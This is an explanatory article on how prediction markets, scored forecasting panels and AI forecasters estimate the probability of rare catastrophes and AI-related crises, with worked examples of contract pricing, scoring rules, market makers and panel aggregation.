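# Using prediction markets to forecast rare catastrophic events and AI-related crises

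## How markets and forecasters put a probability on an event

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. The basic contract, called an event contract, pays $1 if a stated event happens by a deadline and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 20 cents, people usually take the event to have a 20% chance, which is called the implied probability. Traders now set prices on wars, epidemics, bank failures and the progress of artificial intelligence. Panels of forecasters, and more recently AI systems, publish probabilities for the same kinds of events without trading.

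Some readers already use these numbers as warnings. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, examined every trade on the prediction market Polymarket through September 2026. They note that Dow Jones now displays Polymarket odds in its publications, and that an article in a US Army intelligence bulletin proposed using such odds as leading indicators of security threats. The events that matter most for warning are rare, with a chance of a few percent or less in the period asked about. Forecasts of these events are also the hardest to check, because a single outcome rarely proves a 3% forecast wrong.

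### One contract from listing to payout

Polymarket listed 63 contracts on whether the US would strike Iran, each with a different deadline in 2026. One had a deadline of February 28. A set of contracts like this is called a deadline ladder.

A written rule defines what each contract covers. Struct, a site that republishes Polymarket's market data, has the wording for other contracts in the series. Under that wording, only aerial bombs, drones or missiles launched by US forces that hit Iranian soil, or an Iranian embassy or consulate, would count. Intercepted missiles, cyberattacks, naval shelling and ground raids would not. The evidence was to be "a consensus of credible reporting". The price therefore applied only to this definition, which is narrower than "war with Iran".

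A new contract has no price until two traders take opposite sides. In Polymarket's example, one trader offers 60 cents for a Yes share, another offers 40 cents for a No share, and the exchange converts their combined $1 into one share of each. After that, traders post offers in an order book, a public list of the prices at which people will buy or sell. If the best offer to buy Yes is 34 cents and the best offer to sell is 40 cents, the site displays the midpoint, 37%, although a buyer would pay 40 cents and a seller would get 34. When the gap exceeds 10 cents, the site shows the last trade price instead, so the published probability for a rarely traded contract may come from a single old trade.

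The price of the February 28 contract fell from about 60 cents on January 30 to 20 cents on February 21. Two days later, bne IntelliNews' *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran in 24 hours* (2026) reported the neighboring contract's price as a 13% probability of a strike by February 27. The February 28 contract had fallen to 7 cents by February 27. The US struck Iran the next day, and each share became worth a dollar.

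Winning traders are paid only after the resolution, the formal decision on whether the event happened under the rule. At Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the outcome stands and winning shares pay out. Two successive objections send the decision to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, and a disputed resolution takes four to six days. Polymarket says 0.2% of its contracts reach a vote, according to Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*. Its rival Kalshi settles disputes itself. Payment on large contracts can still be delayed. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) describes a contract with the same February 28 deadline and more than $115 million wagered that had not paid anyone by March 3.

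### When a price equals a probability

Suppose a trader believes an event has probability *q*, and a contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs *p*. The trader's expected profit from buying one contract is *q* − *p*. A risk-neutral trader, who cares only about expected profit, will buy when *q* is above *p* and sell when *q* is below *p*, as long as waiting for the payout loses them nothing. If everyone held the same belief, the price would settle at *q*.

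People trade because their beliefs differ, and risk neutrality then no longer guarantees that the price equals their average belief. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) works through an objection by the economist Charles Manski. A risk-neutral trader who expects any profit stakes everything. At a price of 33 cents, a given sum buys twice as many Yes shares as No shares, so the market balances only when there are two sellers for every buyer. The price is then the 67th percentile of traders' beliefs, which may be far from the average. For a rare event priced at 3 cents, the price is the 97th percentile, so nearly all the traders could think the event less likely than 3%.

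Their reply is that real traders do not bet everything they own. They assume instead a common form of caution called log utility, under which a dollar matters less the more one already has. A trader with wealth *y* then wants to hold

$$x = y\,\frac{q-p}{p(1-p)}$$

shares. Purchases and sales must cancel out across the market. If beliefs are unrelated to wealth, that happens exactly when *p* equals the average of everyone's *q*; if they are related, the price is an average weighted by wealth. Under other attitudes to risk the price usually lands within about a percentage point of the average belief, provided beliefs are not too spread out. This is a decent defense of a price of 50 cents. It is a weaker one of a price of 2 cents, because the gap tends to be largest near $0 and $1, and there a single percentage point is half the number.

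Money tied up in a contract also can't be invested elsewhere. Maresca's *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) gives the example of a trader who thinks a 50-cent contract is worth 60 cents. The expected gain is 10 cents whether the contract resolves tomorrow or in five years, but over five years a bond would earn more. So traders leave mispriced long-term contracts uncorrected. At low prices, this mainly discourages bets against the event, since betting against a 4-cent event ties up 96 cents and betting on it ties up only 4.

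Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, model a price as a probability multiplied by a discount for the delay until payout. Their example is a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, in which the No side traded at around 96 cents for months. Traders who were certain that he would not return would pay roughly that much if they wanted a 4.2% return for locking up their money for most of a year, so the price did not necessarily imply a 4% chance that he would. Both large platforms now pay interest on at least some open positions, Kalshi since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025, which reduces the distortion but does not eliminate it.

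### Who publishes the probabilities

Polymarket and Kalshi are the two major real-money markets. Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so researchers can study it in detail; Fan and colleagues count more than 3.1 million accounts since late 2022. Sports contracts and parlays, which combine several bets in one, made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days to November 20, 2026, according to UA.News' *Kalshi institutional trading volume rises 4,124%*. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission claims authority over both platforms, and on December 4, 2026 it approved a rule that will limit contracts on war, terrorism and assassination, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026).

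Manifold works like a market but uses play money, and its users write their own questions. Metaculus combines probabilities that its members enter, instead of running a market. A scored panel is a more selective group whose members state probabilities, are graded for accuracy and have their answers pooled. Some panels consist of superforecasters, people chosen because they were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

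An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with search tools, that produces probabilities for future events. Developers often use markets to build or test one. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, a 2026 thesis, treats market prices as the best available estimate of the true probability where it does not use actual outcomes. A forecaster scored against market prices cannot score better than the market itself.

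### Grading a forecast

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) opens with the example that, in a well-calibrated market, events priced at 62 cents should happen about 62% of the time. A good record on elections does not necessarily mean that a price on an epidemic is well calibrated, and the study uses 353 million trades to examine how calibration varies with the subject, the time left and the amount traded. Checking the calibration of small probabilities also takes many cases. If 100 independent events each have a 2% chance of happening, there is a 13% chance that none of them will.

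Calibration says nothing about whether a forecaster can tell a dangerous week from a safe one. Two common scores capture some of both. Write *p* for the stated probability and *y* for the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p-y)^2$$

$$\text{Log score} = -\,y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

Lower Brier and log scores are better, and forecasters average them over many questions. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. At 60 cents, the February 28 contract had a Brier score of 0.16 and a log score of 0.51. At 7 cents, the day before the strike, its scores were 0.86 and 2.66.

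The Brier score and the log score differ most on rare events. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one who gave it 0.1% gets 0.998, which is practically the same, but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who gave it zero gets an infinite log score, which is harsh but arguably fair for ruling out something that happened.

### Warnings and the forecaster's dilemma

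Two other measures are more relevant to someone who has to decide whether to act. Recall is the share of events that were preceded by a warning. Precision is the share of warnings that were followed by the event.

Suppose a hypothetical country suffers attacks in 4 weeks out of 100. One forecaster predicts no attack every week, and another predicts an attack every week. A third, more selective forecaster gives a 30% chance of an attack in ten of the weeks, three of which have one, and a 1% chance in the other ninety, one of which does. The 30% forecasts count as warnings.

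| Forecaster | Weeks called correctly | Recall | Precision | Brier score, all 100 weeks | Brier score, 4 attack weeks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Never" (0%) | 96% | 0% | no warnings | 0.040 | 1.00 |
| "Always" (100%) | 4% | 100% | 4% | 0.960 | 0.00 |
| Selective (30% or 1%) | 92% | 75% | 30% | 0.031 | 0.61 |

A forecaster who always says "never" is right 96% of the time but gives no warning of any event. The selective forecaster is the only useful one, yet makes more wrong calls. The accuracy figures that platforms advertise can also be high without showing that the forecasts are useful. Polymarket reported in 2025 that its prices were 90.4% accurate a month before resolution, but Fan and colleagues point out that 74% of its settled Yes/No markets resolved No, so consistently low prices would score well anyway. The average Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the selective forecaster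 first, but the margin is easy to overlook (0.031 against 0.040 for "never").

The last column of the table is misleading on its own because it covers only the weeks when an attack came. By that measure, "always" has a perfect score and the selective forecaster looks mediocre. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows more generally that if people examine forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". Its simulation compared the best possible forecast with an "extremist" one that added a constant 2.5 standard deviations to it. The extremist forecast's mean squared error was about ten times as large over all cases (6.96 against 0.67), but smaller on the most extreme 5% of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12).

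The public tends to judge forecasters on that 5%. After the 2008 financial crisis, the press celebrated the economists who had predicted it but showed little interest in their other predictions. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists of involuntary manslaughter in a case about the failure to warn the public; the Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015. Lerch and colleagues favor either sorting cases by what the forecaster said, never by what happened, or using weighted proper scoring rules that emphasize extremes. Recall is calculated only from events that occurred, which conflicts with the first approach, and a recall figure is nearly worthless without a precision figure.

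### Monitoring a known danger and detecting a new one

All these measures assume that somebody had asked the question. An essay in the magazine Asterisk (2026), by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus who now runs an AI forecasting company, distinguishes monitoring a known risk from detecting a new one. The author counts 2,821 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket that monitor risks, with $3.8 billion in trading, and finds them useful for following a crisis that is under way. But a story must be large before it attracts enough traders to give an informative price, so in the author's view the contracts do not detect new risks.

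The essay's example is a 2021 Kalshi contract on whether German COVID cases would exceed 35,000 in the last week of December. It traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it resolved Yes. Kalshi's COVID contracts of that period averaged about $8,000 in trading each, so thin trading may explain the miss as much as poor foresight does. Contracts on war and other geopolitical events can also open late. Fan and colleagues dated 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, and for 76 of them the most heavily traded contract opened less than a week before the event. Panels and AI forecasters do not need traders, but they too depend on people to pose the questions.

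### Three views of what the numbers are worth

Supporters of prediction markets argue that people betting money combine scattered knowledge into a price faster than any committee could, so a rising price deserves attention as an early warning. Supporters of scored panels and AI forecasters prefer probabilities from people or systems whose past forecasts have been scored, partly because they can cover dangers that nobody wants to bet on. Skeptics doubt that anyone should rely on either kind of probability for a catastrophe, because there are few past catastrophes to test it against and many things besides danger can move a price.

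Much of the disagreement is about questions that evidence can help answer: whether prices rise before wars and outbreaks or only after the news, whether events given a 2% chance happen about 2% of the time, and whether markets or panels forecast better than the statistical models and expert judgment that governments already use. Forecasts of harm from AI can also be checked, but their record is short. Markets raise two further questions that mostly don't apply to panels. One is whether a contract on a catastrophe can be settled and paid when the catastrophe happens. The other is whether betting on a catastrophe leaks secrets or gives someone a reason to cause it.

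## The case for markets as an early warning

The case for markets begins with an argument the economist Friedrich Hayek made in 1945. As Asterisk summarizes it, knowledge is dispersed, local and often hard to put into words, and prices combine it better than any central planner could. A shipping clerk may notice that insurers have raised their rates for one port, and a translator may notice a new tone in a general's speeches. Neither is likely to tell an intelligence agency, and no agency would know to ask them. But either could buy a contract that pays if war starts, and the purchase would raise the contract's public price.

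Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, told Nextgov that people in a bureaucracy may know a lot but also know "there are certain things their bosses want to hear" (*Is there a future for futures trading?*, 2004). A market pays people for being right and gives those who know nothing a reason to stay out. A trader who knows that a contract is too cheap can profit by buying it, which helps correct the price.

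Paying traders for accurate forecasts matters most for rare disasters, because a good warning about one usually looks like a false alarm. If an event has a 5% chance, nothing happens 19 times out of 20, and an analyst who raised the alarm each time would soon be ignored. A trader who bought 20 contracts on such events at 2 cents each, with each contract paying a dollar if its event happened, would spend 40 cents and get back a dollar on average.

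### The Policy Analysis Market

In 2003 the US government nearly tested the argument on war and political instability. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had a program called FutureMAP. Its *FutureMap* web page describes the program as a study of market-based techniques for "avoiding surprise and predicting future events". As part of the program, the firm Net Exchange was building the Policy Analysis Market with Hanson and other academics.

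Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* describes the plan, which had about a hundred basic markets. Traders would forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth, US military activity and US financial involvement for each of eight nations in each quarter. They would also forecast totals such as US military casualties and Western casualties from terrorism. The team had hoped to cover the whole world but limited the plan to the Middle East because the Economist Intelligence Unit charged a high price to judge afterwards how much instability each nation had had.

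Hanson thought the most important feature was that traders could bet on combinations of events. They could forecast how stable Saudi Arabia would be if US troops left, and how that would affect its neighbors and oil prices. These are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. An earlier essay by Hanson explains how to get them from bets that are refunded if a condition isn't met. Suppose the exchange refunds all bets on war if Bill Clinton wins reelection. The price then estimates the chance of war if Clinton loses. A second set of bets, refunded if Clinton loses, estimates the chance of war if he wins. The difference suggests which result is more dangerous but doesn't prove it, since voters might turn against a president in the same circumstances that make war likely. Still, a government could get a warning about a policy before adopting it.

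Finding enough traders was difficult. In an early trial, a dozen students traded combinations for real money over a few days and made only about a dozen trades, which Hanson calls "a serious failure". The team then tried an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell, so nobody has to wait for a trader with the opposite view. In laboratory experiments, six traders had five minutes to set 255 independent prices, and the market maker gave the most accurate results. Because such a program can lose money to traders, the project budgeted $50,000 for losses. It also limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars.

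Public trading was due to start on January 1, 2004. On July 28, 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan demanded that the project end immediately. Their statement, which Scoop's *DARPA's FutureMAP* reprints, described it as selling "futures" in terrorist attacks. The secretary of defense canceled the project the next morning. Hanson calls the accusation false and recalls that nobody in Congress asked the team whether it was true, or whether the project could continue without its most offensive parts. The main contracts did concern national conditions and total casualties, not individual attacks. But the senators had some grounds for their reading, because the project's website showed the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack as sample items, and DARPA had described FutureMAP to Congress in terms of predicting a bioweapons attack on Israel.

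Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market* (2007) is subtitled "A Thwarted Experiment". The market closed before the public had made a single trade, and the main loss was the evidence it could have provided on whether traders can foresee a coup or a war. US intelligence agencies ran a market on their classified network in the 2010s. More than 4,000 users made over 190,000 trades there, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rise of Geopolitical Prediction Markets*, but the public could not see the prices.

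### Contracts on the fall of Saddam Hussein

While DARPA was planning its market, Tradesports, a private exchange based in Ireland, was already taking bets on Iraq. From September 2002 it listed contracts that paid $10 if Saddam Hussein was no longer Iraq's leader by a stated date, with the first deadlines in December 2002, March 2003 and June 2003. The prices of contracts with different deadlines show when traders think an event might happen as well as how likely they think it is. If the March contract had implied a 50% chance and the June contract 70%, traders would have been putting a 20% chance on Saddam's fall between the two dates.

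*What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?* (Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2003) treats these prices as the probability of war, which it puts at 75% in early February 2003. When that probability rose by 10 percentage points, oil rose by about $1 a barrel and the S&P 500 index of US shares fell by about 1.5%. Scaling this up to 100 percentage points implies that a war would add about $10 to the price of a barrel and take about 15% off US share values. *Using Markets to Inform Policy* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2009) points out that Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz circulated these estimates before the invasion. Governments and companies could have used them to prepare.

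The contracts were less impressive as a warning of the war itself. Slate columnist William Saletan was publishing his own odds of an invasion, based on newspapers and wire reports. His odds had a correlation of 0.88 with the June price, and Leigh and colleagues found signs that he reacted to news faster than the market did. The market was also tiny, with about $163,000 traded on the three contracts by early February. And it priced Saddam's removal rather than war itself. The invasion began on March 20, but Baghdad didn't fall until April 9, so Saddam was still in power when the March deadline passed.

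Tradesports also listed contracts on whether anyone would find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. A market can combine only what its traders know, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz judged these markets as susceptible as public opinion to being misled (quoted in Midas Oracle's *Irak WMDs prediction markets*).

### Live prices in a crisis

Prediction markets are much larger than they used to be. Asterisk counts 199 contracts on conflicts that resolve daily or weekly on Kalshi and Polymarket, and describes them as a near-real-time tracker of escalation. A price can move within minutes of a news report, at any hour, and leaves a public record of how seriously traders took the report. Prices can also help people judge an event's consequences. When the Strait of Hormuz closed during the 2026 Iran war, the forecast chance of a US recession that year rose from about 25% to about 35%.

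Military analysts call their version of this work indications and warning. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Precision-Guided Predictions* describes it as watching for signs such as troop concentrations, surges in encrypted traffic and evacuations of diplomats. Only states used to have access to the most sensitive signs, but anyone can look up a price on Polymarket. For this reason, the US Army bulletin proposes using market odds as leading indicators. Journalists, analysts and even policymakers increasingly cite the odds this way, according to War on the Rocks (2026).

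Advocates can point to June 2025, when President Trump was openly considering an attack on Iran's nuclear program. The Council on Foreign Relations recounts that many Middle East experts dismissed the prospect of US strikes, while prediction markets gave them a 58% chance by the end of the week. The United States did strike, which gave the market a Brier score of 0.18 (lower is better). An expert who had put the chance at 10% would have scored 0.81.

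The market clearly beat those experts, but it may not have given much warning. The Council reports that seven B-2 bombers were already on their way when the price was 58%. It also advises readers to judge accuracy over many cases, and to allow "a hefty margin of error" because most geopolitical contracts trade thinly. In another case, the market failed: the contract on a US strike on Iran by February 28, 2026 had fallen to 7 cents the day before the attack.

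### Events without a precedent

Economist Rajiv Sethi makes a different argument, about events with little precedent, such as the 2008 financial crisis and the attempt to overturn the 2020 US election. Forecasters have good models and plenty of data for routine events, but for these they need imagination and a way to decide between people who imagine different futures. A market attracts such people, because when all the traders share one opinion, anyone who disagrees sees a bargain and has a reason to join. Sethi therefore sees a price as the result of competing narratives more than as a consensus.

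In late November 2020, almost four weeks after Trump lost the election, prices on the betting site PredictIt still implied about a one-in-eight chance that he would be reelected. The forecaster Nate Silver thought the price was insane. Sethi suspects that some of the buyers were close to the effort to reverse the result, which became public knowledge after the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. If so, the price was a real warning that many observers mistook for foolishness. But Sethi does not know who the buyers were, and the price could also have stayed at 12 cents because betting against Trump meant tying up 88 cents to win 12.

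### Proposals to pay for markets on AI

Existing AI markets fall well short of what advocates want. Asterisk found a few dozen, with $25 million in trading, on questions such as which company would have the top model on a given date. It judged their quality too poor to help anyone make a decision. Several writers want someone to fund better ones.

Nuño Sempere, whose organization Sentinel searches the news for signs of large-scale catastrophes, makes the most ambitious proposal in *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*. Sempere suggests putting 100 questions about the future of AI on Polymarket, each with $1 million in liquidity, or money available for others to trade against. The prices would show how large the risks are, and conditional forecasts would show which risks to work on first, even to people who disagree about the total. Everyone would see the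 same numbers and know that others saw them too. Pundits who understate or oversell AI progress would have to correct themselves or lose money. Donors could also commit funds in advance, to be released if a forecast reached a set level.

Sempere also cautions that good forecasts may reach only a few years ahead in geopolitics, and perhaps much less far in a field changing as fast as AI. A list of 100 threats may also omit the one that occurs. If society prepares well for AI-assisted biological weapons, for example, an attacker may choose something else. Sempere therefore also wants to fund rapid response to unforeseen emergencies, and thinks that a few small forecasting organizations could achieve more than the Polymarket plan for less than the $100 million it would cost.

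The essay *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* asks AI labs, large technology companies and philanthropic donors to fund markets, mainly on jobs. Traders would forecast employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead, and official US statistics, which cover about 830 occupations, would determine the payouts. Other contracts would track AI capabilities, such as scores on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Policymakers would learn something if traders expected rapid progress in AI but slow changes in employment.

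Few people want to trade where nobody else is trading, which is one reason these markets do not exist yet. A sponsor could get them started by offering to both buy and sell, or by paying other people to post offers. The essay leaves open how much money this would take. It also rules out contracts on what AI caused, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. This restriction matters little for employment figures, which are useful whatever the cause, but it matters more for disasters, where people want to know whether AI was responsible.

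A third proposal comes closer to early warning because it draws on employees of AI labs, who would probably be the first to see a dangerous new capability. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* argues that markets would draw out some of what these insiders know and keep the public and policymakers informed, and suggests subsidizing the most important markets. It acknowledges that dangerous information could leak, and that people in the labs might behave worse if they expected leaks. Insiders also have a strong reason not to trade. Asterisk notes that OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets.

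### How a subsidized market maker works

One way to spend a subsidy is on an automated market maker like the one Hanson's team tested. Hanson's best-known design is the logarithmic market scoring rule. The sponsor picks an opening probability and an amount of money, *b*, which determines how much it costs to move the price. A trader can then move the price from *p*₀ to *p*₁ by buying contracts from the program or selling contracts to it. The trader's profit is

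$$b\,\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}\ \text{ if the event happens,}\qquad b\,\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\ \text{ if it does not.}$$

The trader's profit is *b* times the new price's log score minus the old price's. If the new price scores worse, the trader loses money. Because the log score rewards honest forecasts, traders who care only about expected profit do best by moving the price to the probability they believe.

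Suppose a sponsor opens a contract on an AI disaster at 5%, with *b* set at $100, and a trader has good reason to think the chance is 20%.

| Trader moves the price to | Contracts bought | Total cost | Profit if the event happens | Expected profit at a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75 | $5.41 | $69.31 | $9.54 |
| 20% | 156 | $17.19 | $138.63 | $13.98 |
| 40% | 254 | $45.95 | $207.94 | $4.83 |

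The price rises as the trader buys, so the 156 contracts cost about 11 cents each on average. A trader who stopped at 10% would miss some profit, and one who kept buying until 40% would pay more for the last contracts than they think the contracts are worth.

The sponsor's loss is limited. Each trader is paid only for improving on the previous price, so the total loss depends on the opening price, the final price and the outcome. In a market that opens at 5%, the sponsor loses about $300 if the disaster happens after traders have pushed the price to nearly 100%, and about $5 if it does not happen and the price has fallen to nearly zero. If 5% was the right opening probability, the sponsor loses at most about $20 on average.

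Sempere's $1 million per question would create much stronger incentives. A sponsor willing to lose that much on the same contract could set *b* at about $334,000, and the trader who correctly put the probability at 20% could then expect to earn about $47,000, enough to pay for substantial research. The Policy Analysis Market had $50,000 for about a hundred markets in total. Polymarket uses an order book, so a sponsor there would post offers or pay others to post them, but the money would serve the same purpose.

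A market maker displays a price even before anyone has traded. A price of 5% is then only the sponsor's opening guess.

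## The case for scored panels and AI forecasters

The best-known advocate of forecasting without bets is Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, explains that Tetlock was bothered that many expert forecasts were too vague to check and that few experts had to answer for their mistakes. Tetlock's remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. An event contract does the same, but a trader who is wrong loses money, while a member of a scored panel gets a worse score and, on some panels, less influence over later forecasts.

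Tetlock now works with the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs panels on AI and catastrophic risk. Because the Institute pays people to answer, its questions don't have to attract traders. For a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, it recruited 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A regulator could use that comparison to decide which tests to require of AI developers, though few people would probably want to trade on it.

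Choosing such questions takes work. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people, most of them specialists, to build "conditional trees", which set out the nearer events that would most change someone's estimate of a distant risk.

Panelists can also explain their forecasts. Two people may both put the risk of a biological attack at 1%, one because the weapon is hard to make and the other because few people want to use it. A government would respond differently to each reason, but a market price of 1 cent doesn't distinguish them. *The near-term potential of AI forecasting for public* argues that a public forecast needs reasoning good enough to persuade people who have a lot staked on the opposite view. It accepts that large markets give accurate forecasts on many questions, but puts the impact of those forecasts at roughly zero.

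Using money causes two further problems that panels mostly avoid. A trader who expects a disaster can profit more from it by buying more contracts, whereas a panelist can at most win a prize for accuracy. Betting against a disaster also ties up a trader's money until the deadline, which is decades away for a question about 2050. A panelist can answer the same question in a few minutes without putting up any money. But unless the organizers find a way to score the forecast sooner, the panelist also has to wait until 2050 for a score, and so has little incentive to think hard about the question.

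### How a scored panel works

Most current methods come from the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. It won a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, set up in 2010. *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project recruited 2,365 people through professional societies, research centers, alumni associations and science bloggers. Each needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of tests on reasoning, personality and political knowledge.

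The recruits then forecast 166 political and economic events, such as whether all 17 eurozone countries would ratify a larger bailout fund by November 1, 2011. They received $150 for taking part, regardless of their accuracy. A leaderboard showed the 20 best Brier scores, so forecasters could gain status by being accurate.

Once enough questions have resolved, organizers can select forecasters by track record. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, explain that most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of the IARPA tournament. One good year could be luck, but as a group they stayed accurate in later years. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, cites a review that ranks the signs of a good forecaster from strongest to weakest: past accuracy, then measures such as closeness to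 the consensus, then habits such as frequent updating, then intelligence and personality, and finally expertise in the subject. Rewarding closeness to the consensus is worrying for rare events, because a forecaster who sees a disaster coming may be far from the consensus.

Training in probabilistic reasoning and working in a team also improve accuracy. For example, a trained forecaster asked about a coup might start from the base rate of coups in similar countries and then adjust for the latest news.

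Forecasters should also revise their answers as events unfold. In the data that Satopää and colleagues describe, questions stayed open for 106 days on average and people could update as often as they liked, but the median forecaster gave one answer per question and never changed it. A panel's average can therefore include many old forecasts, which is a serious weakness in a crisis.

The last step is to combine the answers. Taking the median, the middle answer, works well in many settings, and one reckless panelist can hardly move it. Martin describes a more elaborate method that drops the oldest 28% of the forecasts on a question and weights the rest. Each weight is the product of two scores between 0.1 and 1, one for the forecaster's past accuracy and one for how often they update.

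| Forecast | Accuracy score | Updating score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 15% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The median is 27.5% and the simple average is about 31%. The weighted average is lower, because the two most alarmed forecasters have poor records:

$$\bar p=\frac{0.8(10\%)+0.4(15\%)+0.3(40\%)+0.1(60\%)}{0.8+0.4+0.3+0.1}=20\%$$

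The method then pushes this average away from 50%, a step called extremizing:

$$\hat p=\frac{\bar p^{\,1.5}}{\bar p^{\,1.5}+(1-\bar p)^{1.5}}$$

The odds change from 1 to 4 to 1 to 8, so 20% becomes 11%. In the same way, 80% would become 89%.

Extremizing makes sense because each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and hedges accordingly. Suppose one has read about troop movements and another about failed peace talks, and both say 70%. Someone who knew both facts would probably go higher, but averaging the two forecasts still gives 70%.

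This reasoning works less well for rare events. The formula cuts a 2% forecast to 0.3%, and it can lower a forecast that should rise. Suppose attacks happen in 1% of months, and several forecasters each raise their estimate to 5% because of different warning signs. Someone who knew of all the signs would go above 5%, but the formula lowers the forecast to 1.2%. It uses 50% as the neutral starting point, when the sensible starting point for a rare event is its base rate.

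Martin tested the method on 694,442 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. Given one forecast about an event that happened and another about an event that didn't, the method gives the first a higher probability about 98.5% of the time. This is an excellent result, but it doesn't measure the effect of extremizing, because extremizing changes the probabilities without changing their order.

### The design of LEAP

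The Institute's main panel on AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025 and will run for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues chose experts whom a policymaker would be likely to consult. The first three surveys drew 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

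Some groups of experts responded at higher rates than others. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who responded. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of the experts invited but 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, which barely changed the results, but reweighting cannot recover what the lab employees who didn't respond know.

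Panelists get five or six questions a month, with background data and written rules for how each will be resolved. They give a probability for an event. For a quantity, such as the share of US electricity that AI uses, they usually give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. Experts earn about $167 per survey and superforecasters about $83. The Institute also awards prizes for accuracy, measured with proper scoring rules, and for the best written explanations. The median superforecaster spends 90 minutes on a survey, and the median expert spends 44, or roughly eight minutes per question.

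LEAP's panelists will answer some questions again in later years, so a change in the forecast should reflect a change of mind more than a change of panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the first repeat, in which panelists were asked again after about a year how AI will affect society by 2040. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth survey, when the panel first considered catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity. That survey also covered smaller AI disasters and losses from cybercrime. At this pace, LEAP can track a risk that builds over years but would miss one that builds over weeks.

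Even careful organizers can misread their own question. LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description in 2030. An answer of 23% for rapid progress is a forecast of other panelists' opinions, not a 23% chance of rapid progress, since someone certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a few colleagues to disagree. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the Institute had treated the answers as probabilities and revised its report after a critic pointed out the error. A discussion under the title *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* raises the further problem that even the slow scenario assumed contested developments, such as capable household robots.

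### AIRO's weekly forecasts by AI models

Human panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried replacing them with language models. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tried this with the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert estimates, and cut the time from months to minutes. In one comparison, the AI panel agreed with a human panel more closely than two human panels agreed with each other. This shows that models can imitate experts' estimates, though the experts may be wrong.

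On September 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts by AI models. According to the Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with only one model from each family. The index combines many AI benchmarks into one score. At launch, the four models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

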